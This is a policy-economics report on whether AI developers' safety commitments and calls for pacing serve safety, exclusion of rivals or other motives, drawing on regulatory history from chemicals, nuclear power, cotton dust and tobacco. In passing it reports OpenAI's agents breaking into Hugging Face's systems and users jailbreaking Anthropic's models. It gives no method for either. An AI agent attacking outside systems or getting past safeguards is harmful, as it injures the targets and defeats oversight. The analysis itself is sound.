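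Their result depends on a rival being close to leaving the market and on the incumbent being fairly confident that it won't have to leave itself. This makes the accusation against AI developers harder to support, because most firms that a rule costing $10 million could ruin are too small to affect OpenAI's profits, and the rivals that do affect them can afford it. The strategy makes more sense if the rule costs far more than that, if it catches future rivals while they are still small, or if it targets a way of doing business, as a ban on open-weight models would.

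Delay can also be a fixed cost. An established firm waiting six months for approval of a new model can keep selling its old ones, while a newcomer with only one model has nothing to sell until it is approved. If regulators examined every model in turn, the wait might hurt a start-up more than the fee.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

An incumbent can benefit from a rule that addresses a real danger. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, was surprised to find that companies sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they sincerely believed drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they profited when their legal competitors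 closed for the day.

Yandle also thought regulators tend to prefer simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and give them fewer chances to make a mistake. He said such rules had "a false ring of fairness". In the invented example above, every firm pays the same $10 million, but only the smallest is in danger of closing. A regulator might choose such a rule for its simplicity, without pressure from incumbents.

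The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this theory to AI. It treats safety campaigners as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers, and accepts that many of the campaigners are sincere. It also argues that large developers already have lobbyists and contacts, and that lawmakers need their technical knowledge to define which developers a law covers, while nobody represents entrepreneurs who haven't founded a company yet. "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture", a paper by Thomas Metcalf in the journal *AI and Society*, discusses the same danger.

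People in the same AI company can support a safety law for different reasons. A researcher may want a testing law because she fears that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, while the finance director may support it because an open-weight rival would struggle to comply. Lobbying for the law serves both of them, so the company's main motive is easier to judge from proposals on which they would disagree, such as an exemption for small firms whose models are too weak to cause a disaster. A company that mainly wants to prevent disasters should accept that exemption, while one that mainly wants to keep rivals small should dislike it.

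The R Street Institute concludes that private standards and insurance would be better than public rules, partly because competing private schemes would be harder to capture. This advantage depends on having several schemes, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning to share one.

### The charge against AI developers

Since at least 2023, critics have accused AI developers of using safety rules to keep competitors out. That October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. The same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Ng and LeCun were mainly defending open models.

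By October 2025 the accusation had narrowed to one company, Anthropic. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wrote on X that it was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, and he blamed it for state regulation that he thought was damaging start-ups. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he repeated the charge in August 2026. Many Americans associate the DMV, the department of motor vehicles, with queues, and Sacks predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". He added that he thinks frontier AI is too powerful to centralize, whereas Amodei thinks it is too powerful to distribute.

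Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. These exemptions answer the claim about small firms if they are generous enough, but they don't fully answer the complaint about queues, since a well-funded newcomer with a frontier model would still have to wait.

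Amodei also said that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. This weakens the case that compliance costs would decide who enters. If a newcomer already needs $2 billion for computing, $10 million in compliance costs adds 0.5%. Kahn replied to Sacks that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000. But opening a restaurant takes a small fraction of the money needed to train a frontier model, so the comparison shows only that regulation and competition can coexist.

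The criticism spread further after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, joined the critics that month, although Cohere had signed the Seoul commitments. In October, *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion column in The American Conservative, argued that heavy regulation would "strangle new companies in the cradle" and raised the possibility that open-source models were the real target.

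The column also describes a way for incumbents to profit without excluding anyone. Developers spend enormous sums on training because their rivals do, and a joint slowdown would let them all spend less without fear of being overtaken. Exempting small firms wouldn't prevent this. The column compares such a slowdown to a 1930s plan by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, who wanted trade associations to keep prices high but tried to exempt firms with fewer than 50 employees. Strong competitors outside the agreement could undermine it whether its real purpose was profit or safety, but according to the column, an agreement with China would keep Chinese competitors from doing so.

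Max von Thun sees OpenAI and Anthropic as commercially vulnerable, which would give them a reason to want protection now. They "don't have huge moats" (lasting advantages that keep competitors away), he told Tom's Hardware, and they also need to convince investors that their lead will last. He wants governments to stop them from forming a "safety cartel". The R Street Institute also describes a competitive market. It estimates that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and says that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with another ten close behind.

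AI labs face real but uneven financial pressure. According to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. A company growing that fast has less need for protection from competitors than one losing customers, though its investors may worry about how long the growth will last. Falling prices aren't clear evidence of pressure either, since they could reflect cheaper computing as well as stronger rivals.

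Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London who studies China's approach to AI, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the calls for pacing was "very suspicious", because Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American prices. She thinks the companies have both safety concerns and commercial anxieties. The calls also came about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Either fear of similar attacks or fear of cheaper competitors could have prompted the calls at that time, so the timing doesn't favor one explanation over the other.

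### What to look for

If incumbents mainly want to keep competitors out, we would expect them to lobby for duties that require a lot of fixed spending and resist duties that fall mostly on themselves. They would oppose generous exemptions, at least in private. They would also show little enthusiasm for free public testing because newcomers could use it too, the same reason Stigler's refiners preferred quotas to cash. Their support for a rule would fade if an amendment shifted its burden from entrants to the leading firms. If incumbents instead lobbied mainly for weak rules, the kind of capture that the experts in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* mostly feared, that would count against the idea that they want rules to keep competitors out.

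Incumbents trying to exclude competitors would want low thresholds, so that a law covers a newcomer before it threatens their business. A law that covers a well-funded rival near the frontier fits the coordination explanation equally well. Covering a company with $600 million in revenue and models well behind the frontier is better evidence of exclusion. Incumbents trying to exclude competitors would want to burden that company, while those worried about a race or a disaster could usually leave it alone. A rule like the Texas truck limit, such as a costly duty on all open-weight models regardless of their capabilities, would be even stronger evidence.

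If a safety law keeps competitors out, the market should also change after the law takes effect. Fewer firms should enter, and more mid-sized firms should close or sell to incumbents. Some should stay just below the threshold at which the law applies, by limiting their training budgets or splitting their businesses. Prices should fall more slowly than before. Entry might drop for other reasons, such as a chip shortage or investors losing interest, so the useful comparison is with similar firms that the law doesn't cover, or with places that have no such law.

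## What other motives could explain the promises?

A developer could make safety promises for reasons other than restraining a race or keeping competitors out. It might want to make a stricter law look unnecessary, earn the trust of customers and employees, satisfy a government that can hurt it, or spend less on training. These motives often lead to the same behaviour as coordination or exclusion, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where they would lead to different behaviour.

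### Heading off a stricter law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that restrain themselves to deter campaigns for a law. People who want a law will organise and lobby for it only if its improvement on what firms already do is worth more to them than the campaign would cost. Firms can therefore prevent the campaign by offering voluntary measures just good enough to make it not worthwhile.

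Suppose a strict AI testing law would be worth $100 million to the public, and campaigning for it would cost $40 million. If developers do nothing, the public gains a net $60 million by campaigning. If developers already run voluntary tests worth $60 million, the law would add only $40 million, which is no more than the cost of the campaign. Developers can therefore avoid the law by providing 60% of its benefit, and the public is no worse off because it gets $60 million either way. This is why Maxwell and his colleagues, after counting the cost of influencing policy, could identify conditions under which self-regulation harms nobody.

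The more serious the threat of a law, the more restraint developers need to show. If a well-funded safety movement cut the cost of campaigning to $10 million, developers would have to offer tests worth $90 million. Maxwell and his colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals, where firms cut their releases as membership of conservation groups grew. They used membership as a measure of the threat of regulation.

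But the public can respond only to what it sees. If the voluntary tests look as if they are worth $60 million but are really worth $20 million, there will still be no campaign, and the public will lose $40 million. Thomas Lyon, one of the model's creators, wrote in the magazine Regulation (2003) that the public was unlikely to suffer, because activists who found an industry's efforts inadequate could still use the resources they had saved to press for a law. That works for pollution that people can measure, but a weak test for dangerous abilities in an AI model might look fine until something goes badly wrong.

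Voluntary measures seem to reduce demand for regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, and found that fairly modest environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. A developer worried about legislation therefore has a reason to bring in reluctant rivals, even if that means accepting vaguer wording. The White House commitments of 2023 included Meta and left it free to keep publishing its models' weights. But an agreement to restrain a race also needs every strong rival to join, so a long list of signatories is consistent with both explanations.

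Timing is a little more informative. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Jasmine Sun describes how public anger about data centres merged in the late summer of 2026 with alarm about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The calls for pacing came as this pressure for regulation was growing, as the model would predict. But the attack was also a good reason to worry more about AI. Someone who only wanted to avoid a law would also be unlikely to ask the government to get involved, unless he expected a worse law otherwise.

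Kevin Wei and three co-authors studied corporate influence on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. They held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. The interviewees were experts from government, research and civil society, and the researchers approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts most often named these channels of influence:

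| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and remedies lawmakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, often in private | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and access to computing shape research | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold or select facts about their models | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to prestigious executives and engineers | 7 |
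| Media capture | Companies pay for content, co-host events or befriend journalists | 7 |

Voluntary promises are mainly a form of agenda-setting. Some experts worried that the White House commitments and Anthropic's safety policy were setting the terms for later regulation. Lawmakers who start from what companies already do may never seriously consider requiring more.

Most of the experts feared industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, the opposite of a barrier to entry. One described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its computing thresholds, so that fewer models would count as advanced. Only three interviewees discussed using policy to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. One said developers weren't trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not yet succeeded commercially, a reason that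 Anthropic's rapid growth has since made out of date. The other said such barriers don't matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

A company might want a rule that is both weak and a barrier to entry. A former congressional staffer told the researchers that a large company may ask lawmakers to write its existing practices into law. The company then spends nothing more, while competitors have to pay to reach the same level.

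The study is limited because it used a small, non-random sample and recorded outsiders' opinions of what companies want. Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy.

This explanation would be less plausible if a company kept up costly restraint after the threat of legislation had passed, or supported a law much stricter than its own promises. Support for a federal law wouldn't be enough by itself, because a weak federal law can displace stronger state laws, which is called preemption. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have displaced several kinds of state AI rule. The company has since promised to rewrite parts of it.

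### Reputation

Safety can also increase sales. The FTC, the American competition and consumer regulator, explains on a page about self-regulation that demand grows when an industry's voluntary efforts make its products safer or more reliable. A bank, for example, might pay more for a model it trusts with its customers' records. Wingrove and Metz report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model gets approval from Trump admin* that Anthropic has long presented itself as more responsible than its rivals.

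Customers mainly pay for the kind of safety that protects them. A bank gains a lot from a model that keeps its records private, but hardly more than anyone else from a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon. Evidence from other markets also weakens the case that customer demand explains the promises. Malhotra, writing for Stanford GSB (2019), mentioned evidence that consumers care about price and not much about corporate responsibility. Lyon thought that green marketing explained only a modest part of companies' voluntary environmental work.

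Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a conflict between safety and customers' wishes. Anthropic says many users of its Fable 5 model complained that the safeguards blocked too much. The company also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, which it said carried "real costs for us with customers". Anthropic was trying to convince the government that its safeguards were strong, so it had a reason to stress customers' objections. If the account is accurate, a wish to please those customers doesn't explain the policy, though a wish to impress officials still might.

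Reputation with recruits may matter more, because a few hundred researchers can choose between the leading developers. But Amodei's "race to the top" is hard to explain by recruitment alone, since telling rivals which practices attract recruits helps them catch up.

Labs might also make safety promises to lower their insurance premiums and legal risk. An insurer might charge less to cover a developer that follows a recognised testing standard. In an American negligence case, a company can point to the custom of its industry as evidence that it took reasonable care, although the court may decide that the whole industry was careless. Shared promises help to define that custom, so every signatory benefits from making them undemanding. But a plaintiff can use a broken promise against the company that made it, so fear of lawsuits should lead companies to promise only what they are sure they can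 do.

Joint promises are an odd way to win customers, because a company doesn't stand out by promising the same thing as its rivals. They make more sense when one company's accident can ruin the whole industry's reputation, as people might reasonably fear after the Hugging Face attack. The best evidence against the reputation motive would be an expensive safeguard that nobody outside the company knew about, or one that the company kept even though it was losing customers because of it.

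### Government pressure

Governments can also obtain promises by threatening something worse. In 1987 Fred McChesney, an American legal scholar, called one version of this "rent extraction". In economics, a rent is profit beyond what a firm needs to stay in business. If a politician threatens a rule that would cost a firm $100 million, the firm is better off giving up anything worth less than that to stop it. The politician gets campaign money or political support and may never need to pass the rule. The threat works especially well on firms whose assets are hard to move or sell, as an AI developer's data centres probably are.

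The US government put direct pressure on Anthropic in June 2026. Early that month, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme that let developers offer powerful models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. On 12 June, the government used export controls to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and Anthropic had restricted it to selected users. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

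Amazon and other companies had warned the government that users could jailbreak the models, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so one member's warning about another helped bring about the restriction. Anthropic objected that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' models could also find. It said applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases.

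Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners the same day, at the government's request. The department lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic less than three weeks after the original order. TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models and tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. According to a source at the company, Anthropic had also added a safeguard against the jailbreak that it believed was worrying the government, although the flaws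 the jailbreak exposed had already been fixed.

These promises clearly followed from pressure, which explains them without a pact between rivals or a plan to exclude newcomers. It is less clear whether officials were extracting a rent, because under McChesney's theory they must gain something for themselves, and the concessions reported here concerned the models' security. The process did give officials a lot of discretion, and critics complained that their choice of "trusted" companies was unfair and opaque. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of intervention "presidential regulation" and consider it less accountable and less stable than a statute.

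A company that has lost its best product overnight to a government order has a new reason to want a law. In its statement about the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Some of the industry's requests for binding rules may therefore be meant to protect companies from officials and have little to do with smaller competitors.

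Government pressure does not explain other events well. When Amodei called for pacing in September, Trump rejected the idea and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Anthropic had also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded in March by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using its models in their work for the armed forces. Anthropic sued and has won at least one early ruling (Gold, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*). If Anthropic had made its promises only to please the government, it would have given in.

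### Relief from spending

The column in The American Conservative argued that a joint slowdown would let developers save some of the billions of dollars it costs to train a frontier model. Maya Mikhailov, the chief executive of Savvi AI, makes a similar argument in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*. She says most business customers don't use the newest models, so developers can make more money by selling what they already have, which matters as they prepare to sell shares to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI have confidentially filed to go public, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

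Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that an expensive race to build the biggest models is a good sales pitch. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the calls for pacing may be sincere but thinks the leading developers would also find the extra time strategically useful. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei is very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. This suggests his concern has limits. It doesn't show that he wants a slowdown because of the sale, and investors might well dislike one.

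A delay also costs money, and the amount depends on whether rivals delay too. In the invented example below, a developer skips one $5 billion training run, so its next model arrives six months later. That model would have earned a monthly profit of $0.5 billion from new demand and $1 billion from customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival.

| Billions of dollars | It slows alone | Everyone slows |
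|---|---|---|
| Saved on training | 5 | 5 |
| Profit lost from new demand | −3 | −3 |
| Profit lost to rivals | −6 | 0 |
| Total | −4 | 2 |

The developer gains $2 billion if everyone slows and loses $4 billion if it slows alone. So it would ask for a joint slowdown but refuse to go first, as a developer worried about safety might. Even the joint slowdown would lose money if new demand were worth more than about $0.83 billion a month. The saving could also be much smaller than $5 billion, because a developer that has already contracted for its chips has to pay for them anyway and would save little unless it could use them to serve existing customers.

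Some evidence suggests that new demand is limited. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites surveys in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, but fewer than 10% used AI agents in almost any given business function. Generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours in August 2025. The article also mentions a trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools, but the tools dated from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

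Averages may be misleading here because, according to PYMNTS, the top 1% of businesses provide the vast majority of developers' revenue from companies. If those few customers want the newest models, a delay could be expensive even though most companies would hardly notice. At Anthropic's August revenue rate of $65 billion a year, losing a tenth of revenue during a six-month delay would cost it $3.25 billion. That is revenue, not profit, but it is large enough to make the supposed saving doubtful. Minyang Jiang, the chief strategy officer of the lender Credibly, told PYMNTS that labs that pulled back would simply lose ground to whoever kept going.

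If developers mainly wanted to save money, they would slow down before paying for training. Withholding a finished model saves very little, so this motive doesn't fit well with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give only selected institutions access to Mythos. The evidence against this motive would be stronger if a developer kept spending the same amount during a slowdown and put more of it into safety research.

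### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below follow from the mechanisms, and a company with several motives may not match any single row. A company's position on exemptions for small firms is the most useful test of exclusion, because only a company trying to exclude rivals has a strong reason to oppose them. Its position on preemption is harder to interpret without the text of the federal law. Support for replacing strict state rules with a weak federal law suggests a wish to avoid regulation, while support for an equally strict federal law could reflect a wish to spare everyone from following fifty different laws.

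| Explanation | Voluntary promises | Binding law | Exemptions for small firms | Preemption of state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Depend on rivals' restraint and allow for checks | Support, if it covers every strong rival | Accept for firms far from the frontier | Accept only if the federal law is strict enough |
| Barrier to entry | Serve as a model for duties on others | Support costly duties that reach entrants | Oppose or keep narrow | Support if the federal law burdens entrants more |
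| Heading off stricter law | Modest, industry-wide, made when a law looks likely | Oppose, or back a weak version | Little objection, and may seek wide exemptions for itself | Strong support, especially with a weak federal law |
| Reputation | Visible and easy to advertise | Support in public, perhaps less in private | Support, since it looks fair and costs little | No firm position, but avoid an unpopular fight |
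| Government pressure | Match what officials want and change when they do | Follow officials' wishes, or seek a statute that limits their discretion | Follow officials' wishes | Support if the administration wants it |
| Relief from spending | Delay expensive training, but only jointly | Support limits on all the biggest spenders | Accept for firms too small to force up spending | Support if the federal law slows the big spenders |

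## What happened when other industries made safety promises or asked for rules?

Researchers have measured what happened in a few cases where older industries made joint safety promises or asked for regulation. The results show how some of the mechanisms described so far have worked in practice. They can't establish how often such promises are sincere, because the researchers picked cases with good records or a famous accident.

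### Chemical companies without inspectors

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme resembled the AI commitments. It followed a decade of bad publicity, including over the 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets, as the Seoul signatories do, and graded its own progress once a year. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies for breaking the codes but had never done so.

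King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the programme reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. Their data were unusually good because American factories have had to report their emissions of more than 200 toxic chemicals since 1987. The sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 did by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

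They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and compared the prediction with what the plant reported. Suppose the prediction, based on similar plants, is 100 units and the plant emits 130. If the prediction falls to 80 the next year and the plant emits 120, it has cut its pollution, but by less than similar plants did.

Companies that joined were already polluting more than comparable companies that didn't. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from looking respectable, and without inspections it can join and carry on as before. Large and well-known firms also joined more often, probably because the industry's bad name hurt them more. So even in one programme, companies seem to have joined for different reasons.

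After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter test that compared each firm with itself over time. That test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it had slowed it down.

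The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a Responsible Care member could truthfully have claimed great progress since joining. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably deserved little credit for its members' reductions. It may have helped non-members improve, however. They improved faster after 1990 than before, and one explanation King and Lenox offer is that Responsible Care drew public attention to the companies outside it.

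The industry eventually tightened the scheme. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

The closest parallel with AI is that companies set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. The dozen or so frontier developers can watch one another more easily than 1,500 chemical firms could, but they publish no common yearly measure of danger, so nobody could repeat this study on them. If the Seoul signatories' models became safer, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether their promises had contributed.

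### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

American nuclear operators built a much stronger scheme. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, a panel set up by President Carter recommended an industry safety body, and the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experts from other power companies, review every American reactor about every two years. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that about 13,000 experts have taken part.

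INPO gives each plant a numerical grade and reports its findings personally to the company's chief executive, who can act on them. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the heads of the nuclear companies also meet once a year in a closed session, where they see the plants ranked from best to worst. A low ranking that his peers have seen is much harder for an executive to ignore than a report that only his own staff have read.

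His colleagues had a selfish reason to care, because one more serious accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, including the well-run ones. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his history of the scheme *Hostages of Each Other* after this dependence.

Poor grades also raise what a company pays for insurance. James Ellis, a former president of INPO, listed insurance rates among the reasons the institute works, alongside confidentiality and pressure from the rest of the industry. According to a presentation by Wallace for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more power.

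INPO could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them. King and Lenox recount that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC could then carry out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In terms of the two-developer game, INPO's reviews raised the chance of catching a careless operator, and insurers, colleagues and the NRC imposed the penalty.

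The evidence that this worked is weaker than the chemical data. INPO reviews every reactor, so there are no unreviewed plants to compare them with, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants. Severe accidents are so rare that a few decades without one don't prove much. Rees judged the scheme a surprising success. Wolak and Taylor, who compared risk regulation in nuclear power and finance, also credit INPO with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives. But the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, saw it as neglect by the regulator. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes a 1987 complaint from inside the NRC that it had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

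AI developers would find INPO hard to copy because they compete far more directly than power companies did. Regulation limited competition between power companies, so an operator that closed a reactor for repairs didn't usually lose customers to the company whose engineers had inspected it. If Google's engineers inspected an unreleased OpenAI model, they would learn things that could help Google win OpenAI's customers. Evaluators from outside the industry would avoid this problem if they knew enough to do the job.

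AI also lacks a regulator with the NRC's standing powers. The American government stopped two Anthropic models overnight in June 2026, but it used export controls, and an emergency order is a poor substitute for an inspectorate that a safety body can report its worst member to. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered an INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would come on top of strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

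### Share prices and cotton dust

A company that expects to profit from a safety rule won't usually say so, but its share price may rise if investors expect the same. Economists test for this with an event study, checking whether a firm's shares moved unusually when news about a rule came out.

Researchers first work out how a company's shares normally move with the stock market. Suppose a textile company's shares tend to rise 1.5% when the market rises 1%. On the day a court upholds a safety rule, the market rises 1% and the company's shares rise 4.5%. The extra 3% is the abnormal return. If the company was worth $200 million before the ruling, investors seem to think the ruling made it $6 million more valuable.

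A 3% abnormal return could easily be chance if the share price often moves that much, so economists average over many firms or events. They also need a date on which investors learned something new. If everyone expected the court to uphold the rule, prices will already have changed, and the abnormal return on the day of the ruling will be close to zero even if the rule is very costly. Other news in the same period can also distort the result, and this is more likely over a long period.

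Two teams used this method to study the same safety rule and reached opposite conclusions. The rule limits cotton dust in textile mills because the dust causes byssinosis, a lung disease. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened the limits in 1978, the new standard took effect in 1980, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1981.

Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, argued that such a rule can raise the profits of some of the firms it covers. If a mill can comply cheaply and its competitors can't, prices may rise by more than the mill's costs, much as in Salop and Scheffman's model of raising rivals' costs. They found positive abnormal returns in the monthly returns of fourteen textile firms over twelve months around 1980, for both cotton firms and makers of man-made fibres. This description comes from Feroz, Haag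 and Raab (1995), in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*.

*The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* (Hughes, Magat and Ricks, 1986) examined daily share returns around seventeen events in the history of the cotton dust rule. No single event moved share prices enough to stand out from ordinary fluctuations. Taken together, the price movements suggested that investors expected the rule either to hurt the industry or to make little difference. The best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23% of their market value. Larger cotton firms showed no advantage.

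The later study is more persuasive, because unrelated news is less likely to affect daily returns around particular events than a year of monthly returns. Its 23% is still a rough figure, since it adds up many small movements that could each have been chance. The textile industry's behaviour also fits the later study better. Its trade association fought the standard up to the Supreme Court, which would be surprising if most of its members had expected to profit from the rule.

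Investors' forecasts can be wrong, so Feroz and colleagues looked at what happened to the firms afterwards. Between 1974 and 1991, the number of large textile companies in their database fell from 21 to 16 (24%), while the number of small ones fell from 81 to 46 (43%). They concluded that the rule had favoured large firms, which could afford modern machinery that was cleaner and more productive.

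The evidence for this is fairly weak. The number of textile firms was already falling before the standard took effect, and cheap imports were rising. Feroz and colleagues also reclassified firms as large or small each year, so a firm could leave the small category by growing. Among clothing makers, large and small firms disappeared at almost the same rate, 48% and 46%.

The cotton dust rule did protect workers, regardless of who gained from it. Viscusi (1985), in *Cotton dust regulation*, found that it brought the expected health benefits at a much lower cost than predicted, though he thought the cost still far exceeded their value.

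Nobody can yet run this test on OpenAI or Anthropic, because their shares don't trade publicly. Google's and Microsoft's do, but both companies earn so much from other businesses that even an important AI law might barely move their share prices.

### The cigarette company that wanted regulation

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over how companies make and market cigarettes. Philip Morris, the country's largest cigarette company, supported it for years. In the second quarter of 2009, it spent $3.9 million lobbying Congress for the bill, according to an Associated Press report cited in the blog post *Philip Morris Spent $3.9 Million to Lobby Congress* (2009).

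Philip Morris's rivals had reason to object to the bill, which restricted advertising and made it harder to introduce new products. Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes, and Reynolds American, its nearest competitor, sold about 28%, as Investor's Business Daily reported at the time. Marlboro was already the leading brand and could manage without much advertising, but smaller brands needed a way to reach Marlboro smokers. An opinion column, Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*, predicted that an advertising ban would crush smaller brands. Washington Examiner's *Altria-vs-R.J. Reynolds fight goes to Senate* (2009) describes how R.J. Reynolds fought the bill while Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, backed it.

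The prediction about advertising has some support. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) cites several earlier studies in which advertising restrictions left fewer firms controlling the cigarette and alcohol markets. Those studies don't measure the effect of the 2009 law itself.

Philip Morris said it wanted to end the uncertainty about regulation, and its internal papers make this more credible. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* recounts that by 1999 the company was privately preparing for regulation while publicly resisting it, and that one presentation from that year called it "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled scientific questions. If the company expected a law anyway, it had good reason to help write it.

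Philip Morris may also have wanted a weak law. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a critique in the journal *PLoS Medicine*, pointed out that the act barred states from setting their own product standards, except on fire safety. The act also required the FDA to consider whether a rule was technically achievable and might create demand for smuggled cigarettes, which gave companies grounds to challenge new rules in court for years. The act could therefore have done little to restrain Philip Morris while imposing substantial limits on its smaller rivals.

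An AI developer might support a federal law for the same mixture of reasons. But Philip Morris had a dominant brand and could try to preserve its position, whereas the lead in AI has changed repeatedly. A developer in second place this year would take a risk by backing a law that made new models harder to launch.

### A privacy law that helped Google without its asking

A rule can also strengthen incumbents through their customers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began enforcing in May 2018, limits what firms may do with personal data. Websites share such data with vendors that place advertisements or count visitors, and they risk fines of up to 4% of their worldwide revenue if they break the rules.

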